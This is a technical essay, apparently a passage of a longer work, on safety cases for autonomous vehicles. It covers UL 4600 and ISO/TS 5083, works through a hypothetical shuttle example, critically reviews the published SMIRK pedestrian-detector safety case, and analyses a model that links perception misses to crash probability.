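The standard contains no test that a vehicle must pass. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard's core chapters consist of numbered clauses with lists of *prompt elements*, topics for the safety case to address. These topics are labeled mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper partly from the Volkswagen group. The lists are not exhaustive, and developers should add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

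UL 4600 covers some extreme situations. In its scope statement for the third edition, UL (2023) describes a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street among hoses and burning debris, the traffic lights have lost power, and injured people are calling for self-driving taxis to take them to hospital. The developer must consider this scene and argue that the risk is acceptable, but does not have to build a car that can cope with it. The argument may rely on excluding such scenes from the operational design domain.

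A developer who leaves something out, however, must argue that the omission is safe. UL gives the example of a developer who excludes snow, which may still start falling unforecast in the middle of a trip. The developer therefore argues in the safety case that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow and, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that place for the risk from occasional stops in traffic to be acceptable.

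Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes two kinds of assessment. Experts within the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman prefers a third party, according to Mobility Engineering Tech. The developer does not have to publish the safety case, and the assessor's report describes how far the case conforms to the standard but does not disclose its contents.

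UL says that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk. In 2020, UL also warned that conforming to the standard does not guarantee a safe vehicle, as reported in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*.

UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the driving, so it excludes prototype test drives to the extent that their safety argument relies on a person watching the road. An assessment under UL 4600 would therefore not have covered how well the operator, Uber's main safeguard in Tempe, could do her job. The standard's scope is wider than that of ISO 21448 in that it includes foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as someone damaging a sensor.

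### Sensing, perception and learned components

Hoss and colleagues reviewed the sections on sensing, perception and machine learning in the draft that went to the vote in December 2019. One clause requires the developer to claim that the vehicle's perception performs acceptably and to support the claim with at least two measurements, the rate of false negatives (objects the system misses) and the rate of false positives (objects it reports that aren't there). Developers may add other measurements, and the clause doesn't prescribe how to run the tests. UL has since revised the requirements for sensors and tracking, so the current wording may differ.

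Both rates depend on labelled data, and UL's scope statement includes the effects of "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data" in training, testing and field reports. Suppose the people labelling a test set overlook two of every hundred pedestrians, mostly in the dark. A detector that misses the same pedestrians gets a perfect score, while a better detector that finds them is marked down for false positives. If the training set has the same gaps, training also teaches the detector to ignore people in the dark.

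The kinds of object on the road also change, and UL lists changes in object types and behaviour among the things to consider over a vehicle's life. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a separate guide, recommends that developers add new kinds of object, such as electric scooters a few years ago, to the data and retrain the model. It also suggests grouping unusual examples by the hazard they relate to. An auditor can use these groups to trace a hazard such as "cyclist hidden by glare" to the images that test for it, though training does not use them.

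Gaps in the operational design domain are partly a perception problem, because the car has to detect that it has left the domain. In UL's example, a developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer can use a map to keep the car off those roads, but must also argue that the system will quickly identify a paved road that has temporarily lost its markings during resurfacing. Koopman (2025) holds that a safety case is incomplete until it covers who or what handles such departures.

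For changes to the model, Ratiu and colleagues point to a clause that requires developers to reduce the risks of software updates, and to a note that ties data collected in service to the version it came from. Without a record of the version, a developer could use good results from last year's detector as evidence for a newly retrained one. UL 4600 does not say how to construct the argument for a learned component. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is meant to provide that guidance.

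### One claim from top to bottom

In slides on the standard, Koopman (2021) sketches a small safety case. The claim is "System avoids pedestrians", and the argument is that the system detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. He divides this into three smaller claims: the system detects pedestrians, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't steer around them.

An imaginary shuttle that serves a town centre at up to 30 mph, day and night, illustrates the first of these. Its developer claims that it detects pedestrians well enough for this area, and first has to define "well enough". A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 25 metres to stop from 30 mph, so the developer chooses a detection distance of 30 metres. The claim becomes that the shuttle misses at most one in 10,000 pedestrians in view at that distance. That rate would have to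 follow from the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. People who step out from behind a parked van need a separate claim, probably about speed.

Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with the main claim at the top. Each claim is called a *goal* and appears in a rectangle. A *strategy* explains how a goal divides into smaller goals, and evidence supports the goals at the bottom. The shuttle's strategy is to argue from a test on recorded encounters, and that argument needs four smaller goals.

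| Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test encounters resemble those in this area | 30,000 encounters recorded on the shuttle's own streets, with the same shares of darkness, rain and children as a street survey found |
| The labels are correct | A second team labels a sample again, with laser-scanner data to help |
| The shuttle misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | No misses in the 30,000 encounters |
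| The shuttle in service is the one that the developer tested | Version records for the model, sensors and software |

The third line uses the rule of three, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 10,000 after 30,000 encounters without a miss.

A *defeater* is an objection that would make an argument fail. Suppose the developer took its labelling rules from nuScenes, which leaves wheelchairs out of the scoring, and the route passes a rehabilitation clinic. The shuttle could then miss every wheelchair user and still record no misses. The main claim would be false even if the street survey, the second team's check and the version records were all accurate.

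The developer scores the recordings again and finds 600 encounters with wheelchair users, none of them missed. That shows only that the miss rate for this group is below one in 200, which is fifty times weaker than the claim. The developer can record more wheelchair users, drive more slowly near the clinic so that a shorter detection distance is enough, or make the shuttle brake for any solid object the laser scanner finds in its path. Each remedy needs its own evidence. The developer would also have to justify avoiding the clinic's street as a solution, because wheelchair users go elsewhere in town too.

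The written case gave a critic a list of statements to challenge, and the weak one was about labels. Writing the case did not improve the detector itself.

### Keeping the claim true in service

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the argument once the vehicle is on the road, using *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the argument. A measure of how smoothly the vehicle corners is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

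Koopman illustrates the need for a threshold with a camera that has a 1 per cent false negative rate. Whether that rate is good enough depends on the rest of the vehicle, especially on how often a second sensor misses the same people.

For the shuttle, a suitable indicator is the rate of late detections. Whenever the shuttle first detects a pedestrian at less than 30 metres, it saves the recording, and a reviewer checks whether the person had been in view earlier. The threshold is one late detection per 10,000 encounters, as in the claim. The fleet has 200,000 encounters a month, so the threshold allows 20 late detections a month.

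A month with 22 late detections would mean little, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have at least that many about one month in three. Such a fleet would have 35 or more only about once in 670 months, so a count of 35 is strong evidence that the claim is false. Koopman similarly points out that a single rare incident may be within the budget, and that only the whole fleet's record can show whether there are too many. Carlson calls a claim "potentially invalid" after a violation, which suits a noisy monthly count better than Koopman's "falsified".

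Late detections are a *leading indicator*, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not accept *lagging indicators*, such as collisions, on their own. They also describe possible responses to a violation, from lowering speeds or shrinking the service area to taking the whole fleet off the road, followed by changes to the software or its training data.

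A violation of the indicator counts against the claim, but the absence of violations doesn't establish it. For example, if the shuttle drives past a man without detecting him, the count of late detections stays the same. Ratiu and colleagues list eleven such objections to relying on SPIs, including that the warning may come too late and that no set of indicators can cover an open and changing world.

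Their remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves. One of their "meta-SPIs" registers any loss that occurs while all the lower-level indicators in the argument are within their thresholds, which would show that the developer had been measuring the wrong things. This is sensible, but it reveals the problem only after a loss, such as an injury to a pedestrian. A second meta-SPI looks more useful because it registers when an indicator near the top of the argument crosses its threshold and no lower-level indicator has done so first. If the top-level indicator counts near misses, the developer can discover the gap before anyone is injured.

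Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect the measurements to the risk assessment behind the safety case and revise the risk estimates as data come in. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. With this approach, 35 late detections on the shuttle would lead to a new estimate of the risk to pedestrians as well as an alarm.

### The argument and the process behind it

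ISO 21448 prescribes a process for finding functional insufficiencies, while UL 4600 leaves the process to the developer and has an assessor check whether the whole safety argument is complete and remains true in service. The standards differ in emphasis, since the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 also covers the period after release.

The difference affects which mistakes are found. A team could search carefully for triggering conditions, test the shuttle in each, and never notice that its scoring rules omit wheelchairs. An assessor who reads the argument line by line is more likely to notice, but can't discover that the camera fails in low sun unless somebody has tested it in low sun. Developers can use both standards, because UL 4600 accepts work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as part of the safety case. Koopman's FAQ describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over such standards.

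ISO's own guidance for the whole vehicle is a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). It applies to cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (level 3) and cars that need no such person within their operational design domain (level 4). It covers development from risk acceptance criteria through design, verification and validation to monitoring in the field, with worked examples that include a numerical acceptance criterion. Its annex on AI is informative, so it adds no requirements. ISO marked the specification for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

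ISO/TS 5083 adopts much of UL 4600's definition of a safety case, with one change. A case under UL 4600 argues that the system *is* safe, whereas one under ISO/TS 5083 argues that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety". Read literally, the second claim could remain true even if something discovered in service disproved the first, although ISO/TS 5083 also covers monitoring, incidents and updates after release.

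In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) take the structure of claims from UL 4600, which also covers infrastructure and company processes, and the risk criteria and validation metrics from ISO/TS 5083. The combination makes sense because ISO/TS 5083 offers guidance on the numbers that UL 4600 leaves open. They also argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for level 3 and above. For ISO 21448, the reason can't be formal scope, because ISO (2022) extended that standard to all levels of automation. Their claim is stronger if it means that neither standard yields a safety argument for the whole vehicle.

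### Criticism of safety cases

The developer writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and usually wants to launch the product. Even honest engineers are prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and writing a document to show that a system is safe encourages it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Engineers had completed it before a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

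UL 4600 has two defences against this, prompt lists and assessors. The prompt lists come from outside the project, and Koopman described the standard in UL's 2020 announcement as a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned". A team that has forgotten about jaywalkers may find them on a list. The lists help less when the team remembered a topic but reasoned poorly about it. UL 4600 leaves it to the assessors to catch this, but the technical assessors belong to the development team, and the independent assessor mainly checks completeness and traceability. Ratiu and colleagues address the bias more directly by writing a counter-claim for each important claim, which gives someone the job of trying to defeat the argument. Publishing the safety case would let outsiders try too, but UL 4600 doesn't require it.

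Critics also object that a standard without a numerical threshold can't be used to distinguish safe vehicles from unsafe ones. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, replies that "safe enough" is not a single number, since any comparison with human drivers depends on which driver, when and where. Koopman and Widen list several conditions that a vehicle must meet together. For example, it should be at least as safe overall as human drivers in comparable conditions, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and avoid driving in a way that would count as negligent in a person. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British study of how to monitor such vehicles, likewise concludes that a single measure based on crash statistics is not enough.

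These replies show that a single number is not enough, but they don't show that a standard should contain no numbers. Under UL 4600, the shuttle's developer chooses the figure of one in 10,000. A competitor could choose one in 1,000 for the same streets and also conform, if its argument is coherent. UL leaves it to others to decide what risk society should accept.

The standard is also voluntary, and Koopman asks whether conformance should remain optional. Governments have begun to set binding rules. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. The regulations require testing, audited safety governance and continuous monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China released a mandatory national standard in August, according to China Daily's *Safety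 standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on new requirements in the United States. UL 4600 could still become compulsory for some vehicles, because UL intends to let standards for particular products require it.

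## SMIRK: a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

Developers rarely publish safety cases, so outsiders can seldom check whether the claims, evidence and numbers are consistent. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish researchers and engineering companies built it in a two-year project so that they could publish all of it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the safety case, and the code and 185 gigabytes of images are also public. The neural network is small and dated, so SMIRK is useful as a worked example but not as a guide to what detectors can do in 2026.

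A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, a learned pedestrian detector checks the camera image. If it finds a pedestrian, a second learned component, the *out-of-distribution detector*, rejects the object unless it resembles the training images. A few hand-written rules then reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes every check, and it always brakes at full force.

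The safety case covers only the learned parts. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, assumes everything around them meets ISO 26262 and forbids using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's six-stage method for assuring learned components. Each stage has an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation.

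| Stage | What the developer has to show | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and its operational design domain |
| 2. Requirements | The component's own requirements capture what the system needs | Numerical limits, and a formal inspection of the requirements document |
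| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, three separate sets of images, checks on each |
| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained a suitable model | Development log, the developers' own test |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no influence on training | A test by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the component is in the car | Simulated driving scenarios, a log of known errors |

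The stages involve 34 documents, datasets and other items, which AMLAS labels A to HH. Six are argument templates and six are the finished arguments. The other 22 include the requirements, images, trained model, logs and test results. AMLAS prescribes these kinds of evidence but leaves their content, including the numbers, to the developer.

### From one sentence to numbers

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. They turned the "only if", which concerns *ghost braking* (braking for something that isn't a pedestrian), into a requirement to reject false positives that don't resemble the training data.

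That second step replaces "not a pedestrian", which nobody can define in pixels, with something a program can measure, namely how much an image differs from the training images. But a person can look unlike anyone in the training images, and a harmless object can look much like the people in them.

The limits came next, and most of them have a history:

- **Four seconds to collision.** This figure comes from an earlier emergency-brake design, and the team checked it against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the other requirements.
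- **At least 93 per cent of pedestrians recognised within 80 metres.** Borg and colleagues reused this number from an example in the AMLAS guidance.
- **At most 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres, and at most 0.1 per cent false positives per image within 80 metres.** An earlier study of components that supervise neural networks, which Henriksson and Borg co-wrote, inspired both requirements. Seven per cent is also what 93 per cent leaves over.
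- **In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, no pedestrian missed in more than one image.** The team adapted its performance requirements, apparently including this one, from Gauerhof and colleagues (2020), who had worked through the case of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Hawkins was a co-author.

Two further requirements set a maximum position error of 50 centimetres and a minimum speed of ten images per second, and SMIRK met both easily.

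Borg and colleagues write that they validated the 93 per cent empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector reaches 93 per cent, but not that 93 per cent is enough, because none of SMIRK's limits follows from an acceptance criterion of the kind ISO 21448 requires. The safety case therefore argues that the component meets its numerical limits without linking those limits to harm.

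### Eight figures on one road

The team kept the operational design domain as small as it could, limiting it to a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* lists all the objects used, which are eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and five grey shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder). Each human figure went through 616 scripted walks that varied in speed, direction and distance. The simulator labels the pedestrian's pixels itself, so the labels contain no human mistakes.

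Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, with a few images of the cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid for the independent test. This was a good decision, since a model can't pass such a test by memorising its training figures, but it left only three people in the 208,884 test images. Neighbouring images from the same walk are also nearly identical, so the usual formulas for statistical confidence would greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

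The requirement for balanced data has the same weakness. Children make up 12.5 per cent of the figures, close to the 12 per cent of pedestrians killed in Sweden who are under 20, but only one of the eight figures is a child, a boy.

### The independent test

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had not helped develop the model, led the test. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

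| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

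The first row understates the performance of both versions. Borg and colleagues divided by the total number of images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 per cent. Among the images with a pedestrian, the detector found 99.9 per cent on its own and 98 per cent with the guard.

The detector alone failed the limit on false positives, with 330 of them within 80 metres. The rate was only 0.21 per cent because few of the test images contained anything the detector could mistake for a pedestrian. Subtracting the images of the three human figures from the total leaves 1,000 images of shapes, and the detector mistook the shape for a pedestrian in 456 of them. Whether a detector meets a per-image limit therefore also depends on the mix of test images. Doubling the number of pedestrian images would have roughly halved the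 rate without improving the detector.

Some false positives are also harmless. If the detector draws too large a box around a distant child, the test counts that as a false positive, even though the car should brake.

The fourth row contains a discrepancy. One image in five is 20 per cent, so the requirement as first written allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences. The results table allows 3 per cent, and Borg and colleagues don't explain the change. The measured 2.3 per cent meets only the looser limit. Neither version of the system meets every requirement as first written, because the detector alone fails on false positives and the detector with its guard fails on sequences. The independent testers nevertheless concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement. An assessor comparing the two pages should have caught the change to 3 per cent, whether it was a mistake or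 deliberate.

The sequences also show that misses cluster. With the guard on, SMIRK missed about 2 per cent of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 0.4 per cent of sequences would contain two or more, but the actual share was nearly six times as high. Consecutive misses are more dangerous than scattered ones, and working out how image errors lead to crashes requires a separate analysis.

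### What the guard cost

SMIRK's guard is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then reconstructs it. The developers trained it on the same images as the detector. It reconstructs unfamiliar things less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error marks the object as an outlier. The validation images included cylinders as outliers, and the developers set the error threshold so that the guard would reject about as many images as there were cylinders.

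On the test data, the guard rejected every cube and pyramid, and false positives within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23. It also rejected people, adding 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car.

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker ("male") | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman ("female") | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

These counts cover all distances, and most of the child's misses were beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements. The test can't show a bias against men, because each group has only one figure, but the result looks like one because Borg and colleagues label the first two rows male and female. The worker's clothes are a more likely cause, since the training figures wore casual or business dress, but Borg and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

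The detector had learned to recognise a kind of pedestrian it had never seen, but the guard prevented the car from using that ability. The guard was working as intended, because the worker was unlike the training data. The second half of the top-level requirement was meant to stop the car from braking for things that aren't pedestrians, but its substitute also stopped the car from braking for some pedestrians.

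SMIRK's overall miss rate was 3.2 per cent, but its miss rate for the worker was much higher. All three figures followed the same scripts, so roughly a third of the images within 50 metres show him, and SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of those, which is above the 7 per cent limit. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the hardest case, but not for the worker. On a real country road, people in work clothes are among the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet.

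Added misses were inevitable because SMIRK brakes only when the detector and the guard agree. The guard examines only objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so it can remove false positives but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. A design that braked when either of two recognisers detected a person would have fewer misses but more ghost braking. Salay and colleagues suggest using several recognisers and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a possible miss, which is closer to this second design.

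Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the car encounters such shapes compared with pedestrians. In the test, the guard prevented a false detection in 46 per cent of the images with a shape and caused a new miss in 1.4 per cent of the images with a pedestrian. If the two errors did equal harm, the guard would prevent more harm than it caused as long as the car encountered more than about one shape for every 33 pedestrians. Nobody knows the actual ratio on Swedish roads, and the two errors do not do equal harm.

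The hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking but easier to control, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can do nothing when the car suddenly brakes by itself. This reasoning favours a guard that errs towards not braking, and it relies on an attentive driver, as Uber's reasoning did in Tempe. Once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection can disable automatic braking for the rest of an encounter.

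The team needed several attempts to get the guard to work. They first gave it the whole camera image. This was promising for noticing nightfall or heavy fog, which would help a car detect that it has left its operational design domain, but a pyramid takes up too little of the image to change the overall error much. Cropping the image to the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better. The guard was so unreliable within ten metres that they switched it off at that range.

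### Twenty-five simulated encounters

To test the complete braking system, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, direction and speed, and the car's distance and speed. From the 2,430 possible combinations, they selected 25 that together include every pair of values for any two of these variables, a common way to limit the number of tests. In another 13 scenarios, shapes crossed the road instead of a pedestrian.

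SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, each time at the first image after the radar's warning, and never braked for a shape. The team repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in their numerical settings, and SMIRK passed again. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample, we could conclude only that the brake fails to respond in fewer than about 6 per cent of encounters. Four of the original 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, too few to expose the problem seen in the image test.

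The car still hit the pedestrian in two cases. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s. The late encounter can't fully explain the second result, because by rough arithmetic, steady braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 6 m/s. Something in the simulated car apparently delayed the braking, but the recorded measurements don't show the delay.

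### Lessons and limits

Borg and colleagues think the main weakness of simulated data is that the objects other than pedestrians vary too little. A real camera records dogs, bins and road signs even if nobody planned for them, but in SMIRK's images only the scripted figures and the clouds moved. Images with a cylinder made up only 0.23 per cent of the development data, but without them the detector could not tell pedestrians from shapes. The researchers think it is still an open question how to specify such counterexamples for a simulator. The radar was also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes.

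The team also had to agree on what it was measuring. Newcomers found it hard to accept that a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive, so the group eventually reserved that term for the image test and used "ghost braking" for errors by the car itself. Any formula for choosing the "best" version of the model gives some errors more weight than others, and the team picked a simple one that an assessor could understand.

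The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might imply liability, and legal discussions could stall the work, so the group removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this omission weakens their study. It would be more serious in the safety case for a real car, where somebody has to answer for each claim.

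AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes a later extension that adds 104 sequences with several pedestrians, which the original design domain excluded. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error, which have no fixed set of labelled images to check.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS as laborious, largely manual and focused on the period before release. SMIRK supports the first two complaints, since even one pedestrian on an empty road required a large safety case. The third is only partly fair, because the last stage of AMLAS includes an argument that the requirements will still hold in operation. In SMIRK, that argument relies on the guard, and nothing like UL 4600's safety performance indicators tests it. If SMIRK were in service, its operator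 could save the image each time the guard rejected a detection and have someone check whether the object was a person. These checks would probably reveal the problem with construction workers early.

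## From missed frames to crash probability: a stopped car ahead

SMIRK's safety case never connected its 93 per cent detection requirement to the number of people a car would hit, and other safety arguments have the same gap. The guide *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives two sample claims, that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector finds the traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) object that the guide never explains how the second figure affects the first. They propose a template for that part of the argument and try it on a lidar (laser scanner) detector in a vehicle approaching a stopped car.

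### From single errors to crashes

A *misperception* here is a single frame of sensor data for which the component's output differs from the ground truth. One misperception rarely matters, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. The analysis therefore uses *misperception patterns*, which are kinds of error sequence, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of the frames.

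A pattern is dangerous only in some situations. A *hazardous scenario* (their full term is "hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario") is a driving situation in which a particular wrong action by the car would end in a crash. Waiting to turn left across traffic is one, because the car might set off in front of an oncoming vehicle it has failed to detect. Salay and colleagues pair each such scenario with the pattern that could cause the wrong action, and bound the probability of a crash caused by misperception as

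P(crash) ≤ Σ cᵢ · mᵢ · eᵢ + r

Here the exposure eᵢ is how often scenario *i* occurs. The pattern rate mᵢ is how often the pattern occurs within that scenario, and cᵢ is how often a crash follows when it does. The residual r covers hazards that nobody has listed. Every term is an upper bound, so the result should err towards overstating the risk. Normally only the pattern rate depends on the detector, so developers who retrain the detector can update that term and keep the rest of the argument.

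Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues use a simpler calculation in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper from Intel and Mobileye. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. A study they cite put that probability at about 45 per cent for missed objects on motorways. The product is correct only if errors and dangerous situations are independent, and dense traffic could easily make both more likely. Salay and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the pattern rate inside the scenario. How much an error matters also depends on the setting. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the same failure probability did more harm on open road than at intersections when the car was driving fast, and more harm at intersections when it was driving slowly.

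### Fourteen misses in 55 frames

In the worked example, a car travels at 40 km/h and its detector processes ten frames a second. The car plans to brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop four metres behind the stationary vehicle. It has to start braking about 35 metres away and takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop.

If the car loses sight of the obstacle, it stops braking and may even speed up. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable, which is 0.48 seconds, beginning 19.65 metres from the obstacle. By then the car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. Half a second of acceleration brings it to 9.4 m/s with roughly 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs at its emergency braking rate of 2.86 m/s². (That rate is low. Uber's software could request 7 m/s², and a car with stronger brakes could tolerate a longer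 interruption.)

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The detector feeds a tracker, a program that remembers objects between frames and drops one only after nine consecutive misses. A dangerous interruption therefore takes 9 + 5 = 14 misses. The pattern is 14 or more misses during the approach, consecutive or not. Some of these sequences are harmless, such as two separate runs of nine, but Salay and colleagues assume they all end in a crash, so c = 1.

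Developers could replace that 1 with a measured value by injecting errors into simulated drives. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which the odds of an accident rose to 8.5 times the baseline when the probability of an injected error was 50 per cent.

To find the pattern rate, Salay and colleagues ran the detector on labelled frames with a car ahead, taken from KITTI, a collection of street recordings from Karlsruhe. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from ordinary ones, and took the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval for each miss rate. If each frame has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

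m = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate (p) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

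The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues calculate the exposure by assuming a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The approaching car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022 per frame. The final bound is 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

This number is far too high to support a claim that the car is safe, even though the bound is deliberately pessimistic and many collisions with a stopped car at town speeds are not severe. It looks reassuring because it is a probability per frame. With an approach every 500 metres, one crash in 10,000 approaches is one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or every 125 hours at 40 km/h. Oboril and colleagues put the human rate at one severe accident per 100,000 hours.

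Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the pattern rate, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of frames in them than in ordinary ones. This is because the crowded sample had only 67 frames and three misses, which left a wide margin of error. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same measured miss rate, the final bound would fall to about a ninth of its current value. Developers can therefore use the calculation to decide which frames to label next.

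The small sample also causes a problem in the other direction, because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation for the margin of error, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.15 for crowded scenes instead of 0.11. That change alone would make the final bound about 16 times higher.

### When one miss follows another

The assumption that misses are independent has a much larger effect. It lets Salay and colleagues use 1,546 labelled frames to support a claim about dangerous sequences as rare as one in 10,000 approaches. By the rule of three, testing that claim directly would take about 30,000 complete approaches without a dangerous sequence. Butler and Finelli rejected the same shortcut of assuming independence for aircraft software.

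At the opposite extreme, a detector that misses a car once would miss it in every frame. The pattern rate would then equal the miss rate per frame:

0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 ≈ 0.07

This is 700 times the published pattern rate, and the final bound rises by the same factor, to one crash every seven kilometres. The true value lies somewhere between the extremes, but a miss rate per frame is not enough to determine it. A rate of 5 per cent could mean that the detector misses each car in one frame out of 20, or one car out of 20 in every frame.

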